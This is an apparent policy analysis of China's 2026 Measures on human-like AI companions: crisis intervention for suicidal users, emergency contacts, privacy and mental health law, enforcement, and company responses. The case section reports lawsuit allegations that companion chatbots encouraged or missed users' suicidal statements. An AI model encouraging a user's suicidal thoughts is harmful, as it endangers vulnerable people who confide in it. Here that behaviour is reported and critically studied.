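The project shows that volunteers can find strangers from a few lines of text and get help to some of them. But the number saved is the volunteers' own count, and nobody can know how many of those people would otherwise have died. Huang told the BBC that the software could collect only about 3,000 Weibo posts a day, which let the team save one or two people a day on average. Some of them needed support for months afterwards, which a provider could easily overlook when planning its staffing.

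Intervening would be easier in some ways on a companion app, which has the whole conversation and often a phone number. But people posting in a tree hole write where anyone can read them, whereas Lin wrote to a character she thought of as hers alone.

### Could a stranger make things worse?

Jeremy Daum, the legal scholar who runs the website China Law Translate, thought a human takeover could backfire, Singer and Sheehan report. A user who believed the conversation was private might feel watched or humiliated, close the app and tell nobody else, even if the responder was kind and well trained.

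Users probably open up partly because they have privacy from other people. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk about their health with an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed a computer controlled the interviewer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed their sadness more openly than those who believed a person controlled it. The participants were not in a suicidal crisis, and none were told partway through that control had changed, but the result supports the assumption behind Daum's warning.

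People also seem to mind learning that they were wrong about whom they were talking to. In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the online peer support service Koko, described a trial in which about 4,000 people received messages that volunteers had written with help from GPT-3. Users rated these messages more highly than purely human ones, but Morris said the effect disappeared once they learned that a machine had helped. His account was informal, and it concerned people who discovered a machine where they had expected a human, so it is weak evidence about a human replacing an AI, but it counts against letting a responder impersonate the character.

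Research on crisis lines gives more support for human contact. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes*, found that suicidal callers became less suicidal during the call, and that the callers they reached again were less hopeless in the following weeks. Human contact by text can also help. Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) studied the US Lifeline's online chat service and found that about two-thirds of suicidal users said the chat had helped, and just under half said they were less suicidal by the end. The Lifeline has received 4 million texts and 3 million chats among its more than 23 million contacts since July 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

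None of these studies had a control group of people who received no help. More importantly for Daum's objection, everyone in them had chosen to contact a person, whereas Lin chose to talk to software. There seems to be no trial in which a human joined a suicidal user's chatbot conversation uninvited, so both Daum's warning and the case for the takeover rest on evidence from other situations.

The best argument for the takeover is that a trained person can do things a chatbot can't. A responder can notice that Lin's answers have become shorter, ask a colleague for a second opinion, tell an ambulance crew which building to go to and ring her the next day. The operator in Zhengzhou called the police although the caller had refused to say where she was, and by the next day the caller was planning to seek treatment at a hospital. But this is a single case from a newspaper, and newspapers are less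 likely to feature people who resented such an intervention.

Crisis lines try to avoid acting against callers' wishes. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the US Lifeline from people at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in 76.4% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%.

A provider could follow the same order. It could explain at registration that trained staff may join the conversation in an emergency, then ask when one arises, "Would you like to talk to a person now?" If Lin says no, the chatbot could keep the hotline number on the screen while a responder watches for signs of immediate danger. The responder would join uninvited only if those signs appeared. The Draft did not allow this, but the Measures do.

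Warning users in advance would remove much of the shock that worried Daum. But if people confide in a companion partly because no human is listening, some will say less once they know that one might be, and the software will have fewer explicit statements to detect. A provider could measure this effect by comparing what users disclose before and after it introduces the warning. Until one does, asking first seems safer for most users, since a person who has agreed to talk is more likely to stay in the conversation.

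## Does contacting a guardian or emergency contact protect the user?

Contacting a relative or friend probably helps a suicidal user if she chose that person in advance and the person knows what to do. There is much less evidence that an unexpected call helps when she only entered the person's name to open an account, and the Measures require no more than that. A call can also alert someone she is afraid of. In China it may lead to psychiatric treatment against her will, and users who expect a call may stop telling the chatbot that they are suicidal.

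### From the registration form to the call

Articles 12 and 13 of the Measures require providers to collect a contact's details and call that person in a crisis. In City-Yuwa Partners' translation, the full text does not cover how to verify the contact, what to tell them, or what to do if they don't answer.

Suppose Lin, the invented user who lost her savings, is signing up for a companion app. If the form only has an "emergency contact" box, she may enter anyone just to continue. A better form would explain when the provider will call the contact and ask whom she would want to hear from in a crisis. It would also let her name people the provider should never call.

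The provider then has to check that the contact is real. A code sent by text message would confirm only that the number works. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults, goes further. The person Lin names has to accept an invitation within a week, and if they decline or don't reply, she can choose someone else, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. A similar invitation from a companion app would have the drawback of revealing that Lin uses one.

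For a minor, the provider also needs to know that the user is a minor and that the adult named is the guardian. Just Security found that the privacy policy of Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, stated only that the app "may" require age verification. A 15-year-old who registers as an adult could name a classmate as the emergency contact.

A person should review the alert before the provider calls anyone. In the earlier example of a service with a million weekly users, software alone produced about 1,000 false alarms a week, even after a second check. The Measures don't require human review, but at OpenAI, trained staff review every alert before it goes out. The company aims to complete each review in under an hour, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). That may be too slow for someone who says she will kill herself tonight.

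ChatGPT also warns the user that it may notify her contact, and suggests ways she could start the conversation herself. The warning gives Lin a chance to say that her husband is the problem and that the provider should call her sister. But she might close the app, so the provider should already have the hotline number on the screen when the warning appears.

The message can be short. In its sample, OpenAI tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to get in touch with the user. OpenAI includes no chat content and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. Lin's sister would need to know that Lin may be in danger tonight and which numbers to call if she can't reach her, but not about the gambling or the virtual boyfriend.

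The sister may well be asleep at one in the morning. It is unclear whether one unanswered text would satisfy a duty to "promptly contact" her. A sensible provider would phone as well as text, try a second contact, and call the police or an ambulance if the danger was immediate. OpenAI allows only one trusted contact and describes no next step if that person doesn't respond. It tells users that the feature is not an emergency service.

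### What does Chinese privacy law allow?

The Measures require providers to contact someone in a crisis, but Article 16 bars them from giving interaction data to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the user clearly agrees. The Personal Information Protection Law resolves most of this conflict. Article 13 of that law, in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), lists seven grounds for handling personal information, and only the first is consent. Two of the others matter here:

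- The company needs the information to fulfil a statutory duty or obligation.
- The company needs it to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency.

The emergency ground seems clearly to cover a call to Lin's sister after Lin writes that she is going to kill herself tonight. Article 13 of the Measures also requires a call if Lin only mentions that she lost her savings last month and the loss is "major", but a loss that has already happened is not obviously an emergency. The provider would then have to argue that the Measures create a "statutory" obligation, which a lawyer could dispute because they are only departmental rules. Consent at registration would give the provider a safer basis for calls about money.

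Health information is "sensitive" under the same law and normally needs separate consent. Almost any warning about suicide reveals something about a person's health, so requiring that consent in an emergency would make the emergency ground nearly useless. The more natural reading is that the emergency ground removes this requirement too.

Even in an emergency, Article 6 of the privacy law requires the provider to use the method with the least effect on the person's rights, which favours a short warning over a transcript. The warning arguably isn't interaction data, although the provider draws it from the conversation. If there is no time to tell Lin about the call first, Article 18 requires the provider to tell her once the emergency is over.

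Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse decisions that software makes alone and that have a major influence on their rights and interests. A decision to tell a family that a relative is suicidal probably qualifies, which is a legal reason to have a human review it first, even though the Measures leave that review optional.

The privacy law also protects the contact, whose name and number the provider holds. Article 17 requires companies to notify people before handling their information. In countries where OpenAI needs a legal basis to process contacts' details, it says it relies on its "legitimate interests", but the Chinese law has no general legal basis of that kind. Asking the contact to agree would therefore help a Chinese provider comply with the privacy law and show that the contact is real.

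### What can the family do once it knows?

In China, relatives who receive a call can do more than comfort the user, because the Mental Health Law gives families a large role in psychiatric care. The legislature passed the law in 2012, and China Justice Observer's *Mental Health Law of China* (2018) records an amendment in 2018. The articles cited below come from the original text in CECC's *Mental Health Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012).

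Article 21 requires family members to help a relative who may have a mental disorder to get medical care. If someone with a suspected disorder has harmed themselves or is in danger of doing so, Article 28 requires close relatives, the employer and the local police to stop them and take them to a hospital for diagnosis. The hospital must keep the person there while a psychiatrist examines them. Article 28 does not mention friends, so a friend whom Lin named could stay with her but would have no formal role in getting her diagnosed.

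Inpatient treatment is voluntary by default. If a psychiatrist finds that a patient has a severe mental disorder and is a danger to themselves, the guardian decides whether the hospital admits them, and can demand their discharge at any time. If the patient endangers others, the family can ask for a second opinion but can't decide the matter, as *Notes on psychiatrist liability around the world regarding suicide* explains.

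This power can harm the user whether relatives refuse hospitalization or consent to it. A father who thinks depression is laziness can keep his daughter out of hospital, and a husband who wants his wife out of the way can agree to her confinement if a psychiatrist makes the diagnosis. In *强制性治疗精神病人权利救济之程序保障* (2016), the legal scholar 郑世保 argued that relatives had too much power in self-harm cases and proposed letting patients have an appointed agent as a check.

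Most calls would not end in involuntary admission, since many suicidal people have no severe mental disorder. But hospitals may not always apply the legal criteria strictly. A national study, *The Implementation of China's Mental Health Law-Defined Risk Criteria for Involuntary Admission*, found that only 45.3% of involuntary admissions met the law's risk criteria. Ma and Shao (2019), of the Shanghai Mental Health Center, replied in a commentary that the study counted only attacks and aggression, while the law also covers danger that has not yet led to any act. If they are right, 45.3% is too low, but their commentary doesn't establish the true figure.

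The Mental Health Law also requires counsellors to keep their clients' secrets. That duty applies to people who offer counselling, so it would not obviously cover a companion app, even if Lin has told the app far more than she would tell a counsellor.

### The evidence for involving other people

A relative can do things that a chatbot or a hotline can't. Lin's sister can go to her flat, put dangerous things out of reach, stay until morning and take her to a doctor. She may also know that Lin has been through this before and what helped then.

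The closest evidence comes from a US trial of a programme in which suicidal teenagers chose adults to support them. Staff trained those adults and phoned them weekly for three months. King, Arango and colleagues (2019) followed up 448 of the teenagers 11 to 14 years after they had been in psychiatric hospital. Two of the 223 in the programme had died, compared with 13 of the 225 who received only the usual care. These numbers are small and include deaths from causes other than suicide. The original trial had also found no effect on suicide attempts, so the later difference is encouraging but hard to explain.

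Safety planning has a larger body of evidence. A patient and a clinician write down the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to call and how to make the home safer. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 patients at US veterans' emergency departments. Over the next six months, 3.03% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of those who received usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

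A randomised trial with a Chinese site, Yuncheng, also supports follow-up contact. Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues (2008) gave people who had attempted suicide an hour-long information session and nine follow-up contacts. After 18 months, 0.2% of this group had died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who received usual care. Health workers made the contacts, so the trial provides little evidence about relatives. Still, it suggests that a provider should check on Lin again the following week, which the Measures don't require.

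All three programmes prepared people in advance or kept in touch for months. A single unexpected message to an untrained relative is a much weaker intervention, and there seems to be no trial of one. A provider could cheaply give contacts some preparation by sending them a page of advice when they accept the role. OpenAI asks contacts to check in, listen and help the user find further support, and doesn't expect them to act as counsellors.

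### When the contact is the problem

The guardian or emergency contact may be the reason the user is suicidal. *Risk factors for suicide in China* (Phillips, Yang and colleagues, 2002) compared 519 people who had died by suicide with 536 who had died of other injuries, and found that a severe conflict with another person in the last two days of life was one of the main risk factors. The study is old and doesn't show how many of these conflicts were with relatives, but quarrels with a spouse or parent must have been common among them.

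Contacting a user's family can also reveal a secret. In a UN Development Programme survey, *Being LGBTI in China* (2016), only about 15% of sexual and gender minority respondents had come out to their families. If a young man tells his AI boyfriend that he wants to die, even a message with no chat content may lead his parents to ask what he was using the app for and to demand his phone. If a girl has told the app that her father hits her, he learns from the message that she has been talking to someone.

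Article 13 of the Measures leaves some room to avoid these harms. It requires the provider to contact the guardian *or* the emergency contact, so if both are on file, a provider that knows the father is violent could contact the aunt instead. A reviewer who read the last 30 messages might notice the violence, or the chatbot could ask, "Is it safe for us to contact your father?" A provider that automatically messages the first number on file would miss it.

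董 and 汪 want the contact to have a bigger role for users with an intellectual disability or mental health problems. Their proposed clause would require the contact's consent before such a user could have emotional companionship. They also write that the contact should receive risk alerts, be reachable in an emergency and help with decisions, but should not control access to the service. These positions seem to conflict. If the contact were a controlling husband, he could refuse consent and so decide whether his wife may use the app.

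False alarms also do harm, though less than a call to an abuser. A woman writing a sad story may have to explain herself to her frightened mother at midnight. If this happens twice, the mother may ignore a third message, even if that one is accurate.

### Will users stop confiding?

Some users will say less once they know that the app may call their family. In a US experiment, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played 562 high school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. Students were also more likely to say they would return for another visit if the promise was unconditional (72%) than if the doctor explained that there were exceptions (62%). The students only imagined the visit, so real patients may behave differently.

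Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues (2003) studied a situation closer to that on a companion app. They compared two groups of teenagers, one of which had learned beforehand that the researchers would break confidentiality over suicidal thoughts. Far fewer teenagers in that group reported such thoughts.

Adults also hide suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 US therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Chinese users have a similar reason to hide suicidal thoughts, since the relative who is contacted may be the one who consents to hospitalizing them.

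Calling a user's contacts could prevent fewer suicide attempts overall if it discourages users from disclosing their intentions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 users would tell an app that they intend to die, and that a good reply with a hotline number would prevent five attempts among them, while calling their contacts would prevent two more. If the prospect of a call leads more than 29% of these users to say nothing, the provider prevents fewer attempts than if it never called anyone (71% of seven is just under five). In Ford's experiment, willingness to disclose was about a sixth lower without the promise of confidentiality, which is below that threshold. But if calls prevented only one extra attempt, the threshold would also be about a sixth. No provider has published the real figures for this calculation.

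A provider can reduce the problem by letting users choose the contact, promising not to share chats, and calling only when the danger is serious. Hiding the policy would be less honest, and it would avoid the problem only until the first users found out.

### Earlier schemes that alerted friends or police

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned Twitter for signs of distress. It alerted users when someone they followed posted something worrying, without that person's knowledge or consent. Critics pointed out that followers include bullies and stalkers, and Samaritans suspended the app after nine days. The tweets were public, so an alert based on a private conversation with an AI companion would be more intrusive.

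Facebook alerted emergency services instead. It reported in 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year, but it did not publish how many had been in danger or what happened to them. The New York Times described one case in Ohio in which an officer visited a woman after an alert from Facebook. She said she was not suicidal, but he told her she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody. Facebook did not run the system in the European Union because of privacy law there.

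Police can reach a user who has no contact on file or whose contact doesn't answer, so a provider needs some way to call the police. But a visit from an officer frightens people, and the neighbours may find out. It makes sense as a last resort, when the danger is immediate and nobody the user trusts can get there.

### How other companies choose the contact

| Scheme | Who sets it up | Must the contact agree? | What triggers a message | What the contact learns |
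|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | All users, at registration | No | Clear intent to attempt suicide or self-harm, or a major financial loss | Not specified |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Adults who opt in | Yes | A serious concern about suicide, after human review | That suicide came up, without chat content |
| ChatGPT parental alerts | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts | Yes | Signs of acute distress, after human review | A warning, with only the details needed for safety |
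| Instagram parental alerts | Parent and teenager, through supervision tools | Yes | Repeated searches about suicide or self-harm | That the teenager made such searches |

Meta announced the Instagram alerts in February 2026 and said it was building similar ones for teenagers' conversations with its AI. Character.AI has a weaker tool, a weekly summary that teenagers have been able to send to a parent since March 2025. It shows how long they spend on the platform and which characters they talk to, but it contains no chat content and isn't a crisis alert. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

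OpenAI's scheme requires more of the contact and less of the user than China's draft rules do. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. For adults, the scheme depends on consent, so it avoids most of the harm an unwanted call could do, but it protects only people who sign up.

The number of people using ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature may be small. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, where it doesn't yet work, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app.

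People in the most danger may also be the least likely to name an emergency contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Someone who believes that is unlikely to give a friend's number during a crisis. But members of peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts told another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, that they wanted to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

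The Measures rightly have providers ask for a contact at sign-up, when the user is probably not in crisis. They also allow a provider to add the safeguards OpenAI uses: inviting the contact to accept the role, having a person review each alert, and leaving chat content out of the message. But they do not let the provider skip the call when a user in clear danger says that nobody on her list is safe, which is when a call is most likely to do harm.

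## How are the duties enforced, and what have companies done?

The CAC's provincial offices enforce the Measures mainly by reviewing safety reports that providers write about themselves. The largest fine in the Measures is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), which matters little to a big company, but regulators can also stop the service. By 15 July 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had removed customisable companions from their general chatbots. Several smaller apps began checking identities, and at least two now ask adults for an emergency contact. News coverage from July and August does not show how any of these apps responds to a suicidal user.

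### Reports and inspections

Under Article 22 of the Measures, in the translation by シティユーワ法律事務所, a provider must assess its own service and send the report to the provincial CAC office when:

- it launches a human-like interactive service or adds related features
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
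- the service may pose a risk to national security, the public interest or similar interests

The CAC and its provincial offices can also order an assessment themselves.

The user thresholds matter because they require a report once there are real conversations to examine. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% applied to a service with 100,000 weekly users, about 150 would express suicidal intent each week. The provider could report how many alerts its software raised, how many emergency contacts it reached and how long that took. Neither the Draft nor the Measures requires these figures.

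An app that launched before July 2026, stays below both thresholds and adds no new features may never have to file an assessment report unless the regulator asks for one.

A user's death might not trigger a new assessment. The Draft required an assessment when a service might harm the lawful rights of individuals or lacked safety measures. The Measures name only national security and the public interest. A provider could argue that one death affects neither, but the regulator could still order an assessment.

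Providers must also file their algorithms with the CAC under older rules on recommendation algorithms. The Cyber Security Association of China describes the procedure in its guidelines on generative AI for minors (T/CSAC 023-2025). The provider enters details of the company, the algorithm and the service in an online system within ten working days of launch, and later displays its filing number publicly. The CAC checks these filings every year. The regulator learns from them that a companion exists and roughly how it works, but the filing process does not test whether the companion notices a suicidal user.

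Each year, the provincial office reviews the assessment reports on paper and checks the facts. If a provider has not carried out its assessment properly, the office sets a deadline for a new one. It may also inspect the provider on site. The Draft was stricter, saying the office *should* inspect and audit a provider whenever it considered this necessary.

Regulators can summon a company's legal representative or the person in charge if its service poses a fairly large safety risk or a safety incident occurs. Shanghai's regulator summoned Zhumengdao's operator in 2025, before the Measures existed.

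Article 25 also requires app stores to verify that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and to refuse, label, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This gives app stores a lot of power over small companies, but they mostly check paperwork, and a companion that runs on a website doesn't need an app store.

The Measures do not require a provider to report a failed intervention. If an app ignored Lin's statement that she was going to kill herself, the regulator would probably find out only from a complaint, her family or a journalist. Journalists have already prompted action over other problems. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that its journalists tested several companion apps in April and May and found sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap. On 28 May, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district told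 the newspaper that it had got one of the apps, EchoMe, removed from the app stores. EchoMe was still unavailable there on 21 July.

It may also be unclear which company a regulator should hold responsible. 董 and 汪 criticise the Measures for not defining the regulated parties clearly enough and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. This would matter if a small companion app missed a crisis because of a flaw in a model it rented from a larger company.

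### How large are the penalties?

| Situation | Draft, Article 29 | Measures, Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A statute or State Council regulation sets a penalty | That penalty applies | That penalty applies |
| No such penalty exists | Warning, public criticism, order to correct the problem | The same, and the regulator may make the provider suspend new registrations or other services |
| The provider refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious | Order to suspend the service | Order to stop the service, and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
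| The violation endangers life or health, and harm results | No separate penalty | Additional fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The CAC probably could not have set higher fines. In a 2021 notice on administrative penalties, the State Council capped fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. Article 30 uses both maximums. Larger fines for failing to help a suicidal user would need a statute or a State Council regulation.

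The fines are small compared with the cost of a human takeover. A service with a million weekly users might need 56 responders. If each cost 150,000 yuan a year, the total would be 8.4 million yuan, or 42 times the largest fine. But the Measures no longer require a takeover, and an automatic message to an emergency contact costs almost nothing, so a small fine could be enough to make a company send one.

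The higher fine depends partly on luck. A provider could ignore ten suicidal users and avoid the higher fine if all of them survive unhurt, but may have to pay it after missing just one user who is injured. Article 30 also leaves open whether the regulator must prove that the provider's failure caused the injury.

Other laws apply first and can impose much larger fines. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations. A company that wrongly sent Lin's whole chat history to her family could therefore face a fine at least 250 times the maximum for failing to contact them. A short warning with no chat content should avoid both penalties, but a cautious legal department may still prefer not to call anyone when the danger is uncertain.

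For most companies, losing the service is the more serious threat. An order to stop would probably put a start-up with one companion app out of business, and even a ban on new registrations could ruin it if users leave quickly. ByteDance would lose much less if it had to close a companion feature, but a public reprimand could draw attention to its other products. The main weakness in enforcement is detection, because regulators may never hear about a crisis that a company missed.

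### How do technical standards turn duties into tests?

Article 13 of the Measures requires providers to identify risks "promptly" and take "necessary" measures, but an inspector can't measure either without a more precise standard. Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the biggest difficulty with the new rules is that it is unclear when a provider must intervene. She said there is no quantified standard for deciding when a user's emotions call for human involvement.

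Technical standards can set numerical limits. For example, a Chinese standard on training data limits illegal and harmful information in a raw dataset to 5%, according to the Cyber Security Association's guidelines. A tester can check this by counting such items in a sample.

A standard for suicide risk could work similarly. It might contain several hundred test conversations in Chinese, including explicit statements, hints and fictional scenes, and set a minimum share of real crises that the software must catch. It would also need to limit false alarms, because otherwise providers could pass by flagging almost everybody. The standard could also set a time limit for trying to reach the emergency contact.

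No such test appears to have been ready when the Measures took effect. The standards committee TC260 had invited submissions by February 2026. In late July, however, Fan Kefeng, a deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, still listed developing supporting standards as work to be done, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Fan also wanted providers to use the government-backed "sandbox" platforms that the Measures encourage, where companies can voluntarily test products.

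TC260's draft Ethical Security Guidelines for AI Applications, which were open for comment until 26 April 2026, are unlikely to fill the gap. They cover all AI applications and set out broad principles, such as attention to ethics throughout an application's life, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026).

The Cyber Security Association's guidelines, which took effect in December 2025, cover self-harm in more detail. They prohibit generating content that lures minors into self-harm or suicide, and they require a prominent warning before content that might cause extreme emotions. But they do not set out what a provider should do when a child says they want to die. Units of ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax helped draft the guidelines, so these companies had at least agreed on the content ban before the CAC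 published its Draft. The guidelines are an industry association's standard, so they are voluntary.

### What did companies change?

The largest companies removed the feature most likely to bring their general chatbots under the Measures. The feature had let users of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao create or choose "agents", which could be work tools, virtual lovers or recreations of dead relatives. Users could set an agent's identity, tone and rules, and each agent kept its own conversation history, according to Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026).

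| Service | Change | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MoMood | Suspended operations to make changes | From 21 May |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Withdrew its agents | 30 June |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Withdrew human-like and user-created agents, then the remaining agent features | 10 and 15 July |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Withdrew its agents | 15 July |
| Zhumengdao | Added identity checks for adults and announced stricter moderation | By mid-July |

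Doubao's users have until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, Sixth Tone reported. Qwen's users lost their agents' settings and past conversations, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies gave little explanation. Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments". Zhang Linghan thought the platforms were worried about agents that start as tools and gradually become emotional companions, because there were too many to check one by one. Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, pointed to the security assessment and the work of moderating what users create. He told Southern Metropolis Daily that Shanghai's regulator had already removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules. He thought moving companions into a separate app was the cheapest way for a large platform to comply.

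Both explanations are plausible, and neither has much to do with suicide. The ban on virtual partners for minors and the risk of sexual content would have given the companies enough reason to withdraw. The shutdowns are therefore not evidence that the duty to intervene was too hard to meet, especially since ByteDance kept Maoxiang, which is subject to the same duty.

Smaller apps mostly added checks at registration. The overseas edition of People's Daily tried several of them for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026). EVE and MoMood required anyone who claimed to be an adult to enter a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Their developers therefore seem to read Article 12 as requiring a contact from every adult, though the text is unclear on this. The newspaper article doesn't mention any step in which the contact agrees to the role.

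Some apps also lock minors out between 10 pm and 6 am. This may help them sleep, but a teenager in distress at midnight can't reach the companion or any hotline number it would have shown. An app with such a curfew should at least show a hotline number on its login screen.

Hardware companies are entering the same market. On 30 June, the robot maker UBTech introduced human-like companion robots priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. It told Southern Metropolis Daily that it treats the Measures as its minimum standard and sells companionship to adults, not a "boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". That wording wouldn't exempt it from Article 13, which covers any continuing emotional interaction, not just romance.

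### Has anyone tested the crisis response?

The journalists' tests covered sexual content, age checks and AI labels. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) revisited the app 喵呜小手机 on 15 July and found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. The reporters did not describe sending the app a message about suicide.

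In July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. Its targets include AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content, and its second stage covers how well modes for minors work. The published list of targets does not mention crisis response.

News reports from July and August mention no fine under Article 30 and no provider that has published how often it intervened or called a contact. They also do not describe how Maoxiang or Xingye responds when a user talks about suicide. A local regulator may have fined a company later with little publicity, and the assessment reports may contain intervention figures, but the Measures do not require anyone to publish them. Zhang Jiyu, a law professor at Renmin University, said in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that supportive replies and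 alerts to contacts could offer stronger protection "as they are adopted more widely", which suggests many apps did not yet have them.

An inspector could easily run a basic test by registering an account, naming a colleague as the emergency contact and sending increasingly serious messages. The inspector would record what the app displays and whether the colleague's phone rings, and would have to warn the local police beforehand in case the provider called them. Providers must cooperate with inspections, so a provincial office could do this now, without waiting for a technical standard. It could also publish the results without revealing anything about real users.

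### Does withdrawal leave lonely users without support?

Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI, as well as address its misuse. She cites a woman who said other people called her melodramatic when she talked about her misfortunes, and only AI listened.

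Losing a companion could be dangerous for a user who is already thinking about suicide and may have told no one else. If they confide in the ordinary version of Doubao or Qwen instead, the provider may have no duty to contact anyone, because of the exemption for general tools. They could also move to a smaller companion app. Sixth Tone reports that several apps saw an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen. Some of those apps may have weaker safeguards.

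Supporters reply that the rules will improve the products that remain. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, told Xinhua that companies will stop trying to maximise immersion and will instead develop healthier ways for people to interact with AI. A two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, cited by Beijing Review, gives some reason to think long-term use can do harm. It found that companions can ease loneliness but linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression. People who are becoming depressed may also use companions more, so the link doesn't show that the companions caused these problems.

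A better reply is that the Measures allow companions for adults, and the companies chose to remove theirs. Neither this nor Chen's argument about future products helps the users who lost a companion. Nobody appears to have measured whether the shutdowns led to more suicidal thoughts or hotline calls.

The companies could have reduced the harm with little effort by giving users more time to say goodbye, a copy of their conversations and the 12356 hotline number in the shutdown notice. Doubao gave users 12 days' notice, and Qwen gave six days for user-created agents. The Measures, which took effect five days after Qwen switched off its human-like agents, now cover part of this. Article 20 requires advance notice where possible, and Article 16 lets users copy their chat histories. Article 10 also makes providers set safety requirements for ending a service, which a regulator could reasonably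 interpret as including a plan for users distressed by the loss.

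## Would these duties have changed the outcome in chatbot-harm cases elsewhere?

The duties might have changed the outcome in at least two cases, though nobody can know whether any of the people who died would have lived. Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin each told ChatGPT plainly that they were going to kill themselves, according to their parents' lawsuits. At that point the Draft would have required a human to take over the conversation. The Measures, if they cover ChatGPT, would have required a call to someone who knew the user. Both texts would probably have done less for a boy in Florida whose last messages were indirect, and for a woman in Connecticut whose son was a danger to her.

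The comparison assumes that each service was open to the public in mainland China and that the rules were already in force. Most public information about the conversations comes from complaints, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote. No trial seems to have tested the allegations yet.

| Case | User | Within the Draft? | Within the Measures? | Clear statement of intent? | Main addition |
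|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | 14, Florida | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Measures: no virtual partner for a minor |
| Raine | 16, California | Probably | Arguable | Yes, about three weeks before his death | A call to his parents; under the Draft, also a human in the chat |
| Shamblin | 23, Texas | Probably | Arguable | Yes, about four hours before his death | Draft: a human in the chat. Measures: a call to his contact |
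| Lines | Adult, survived | Probably | Arguable | Yes, during the attempt | Perhaps too late to matter |
| Adams and Soelberg | 56, Connecticut | Probably | Arguable | None known | Little |

### Garcia: a companion app and a 14-year-old

Character.AI is a companion platform, so both texts would clearly cover it. In Singer and Sheehan's summary of her lawsuit, Megan Garcia alleges that her son became deeply invested in a character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. News reports in 2024 described messages in which he told the character about thoughts of suicide, and a last exchange in which he wrote about coming home to it.

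Under the Draft, the earlier messages should at least have led to a reply template and an offer of professional help. The last exchange would probably not have triggered a human takeover, because the boy wrote that he was coming home and did not explicitly say he intended to die. A person who had read the whole conversation might have understood him, but the Draft would have brought one in only after an explicit statement. The Draft's safety alerts for guardians would have given his mother a slightly better chance of finding out.

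The Measures' ban on virtual partners for minors would have applied much earlier. He could have evaded it by using an adult's details, but it would not have depended on software correctly interpreting his messages on one night.

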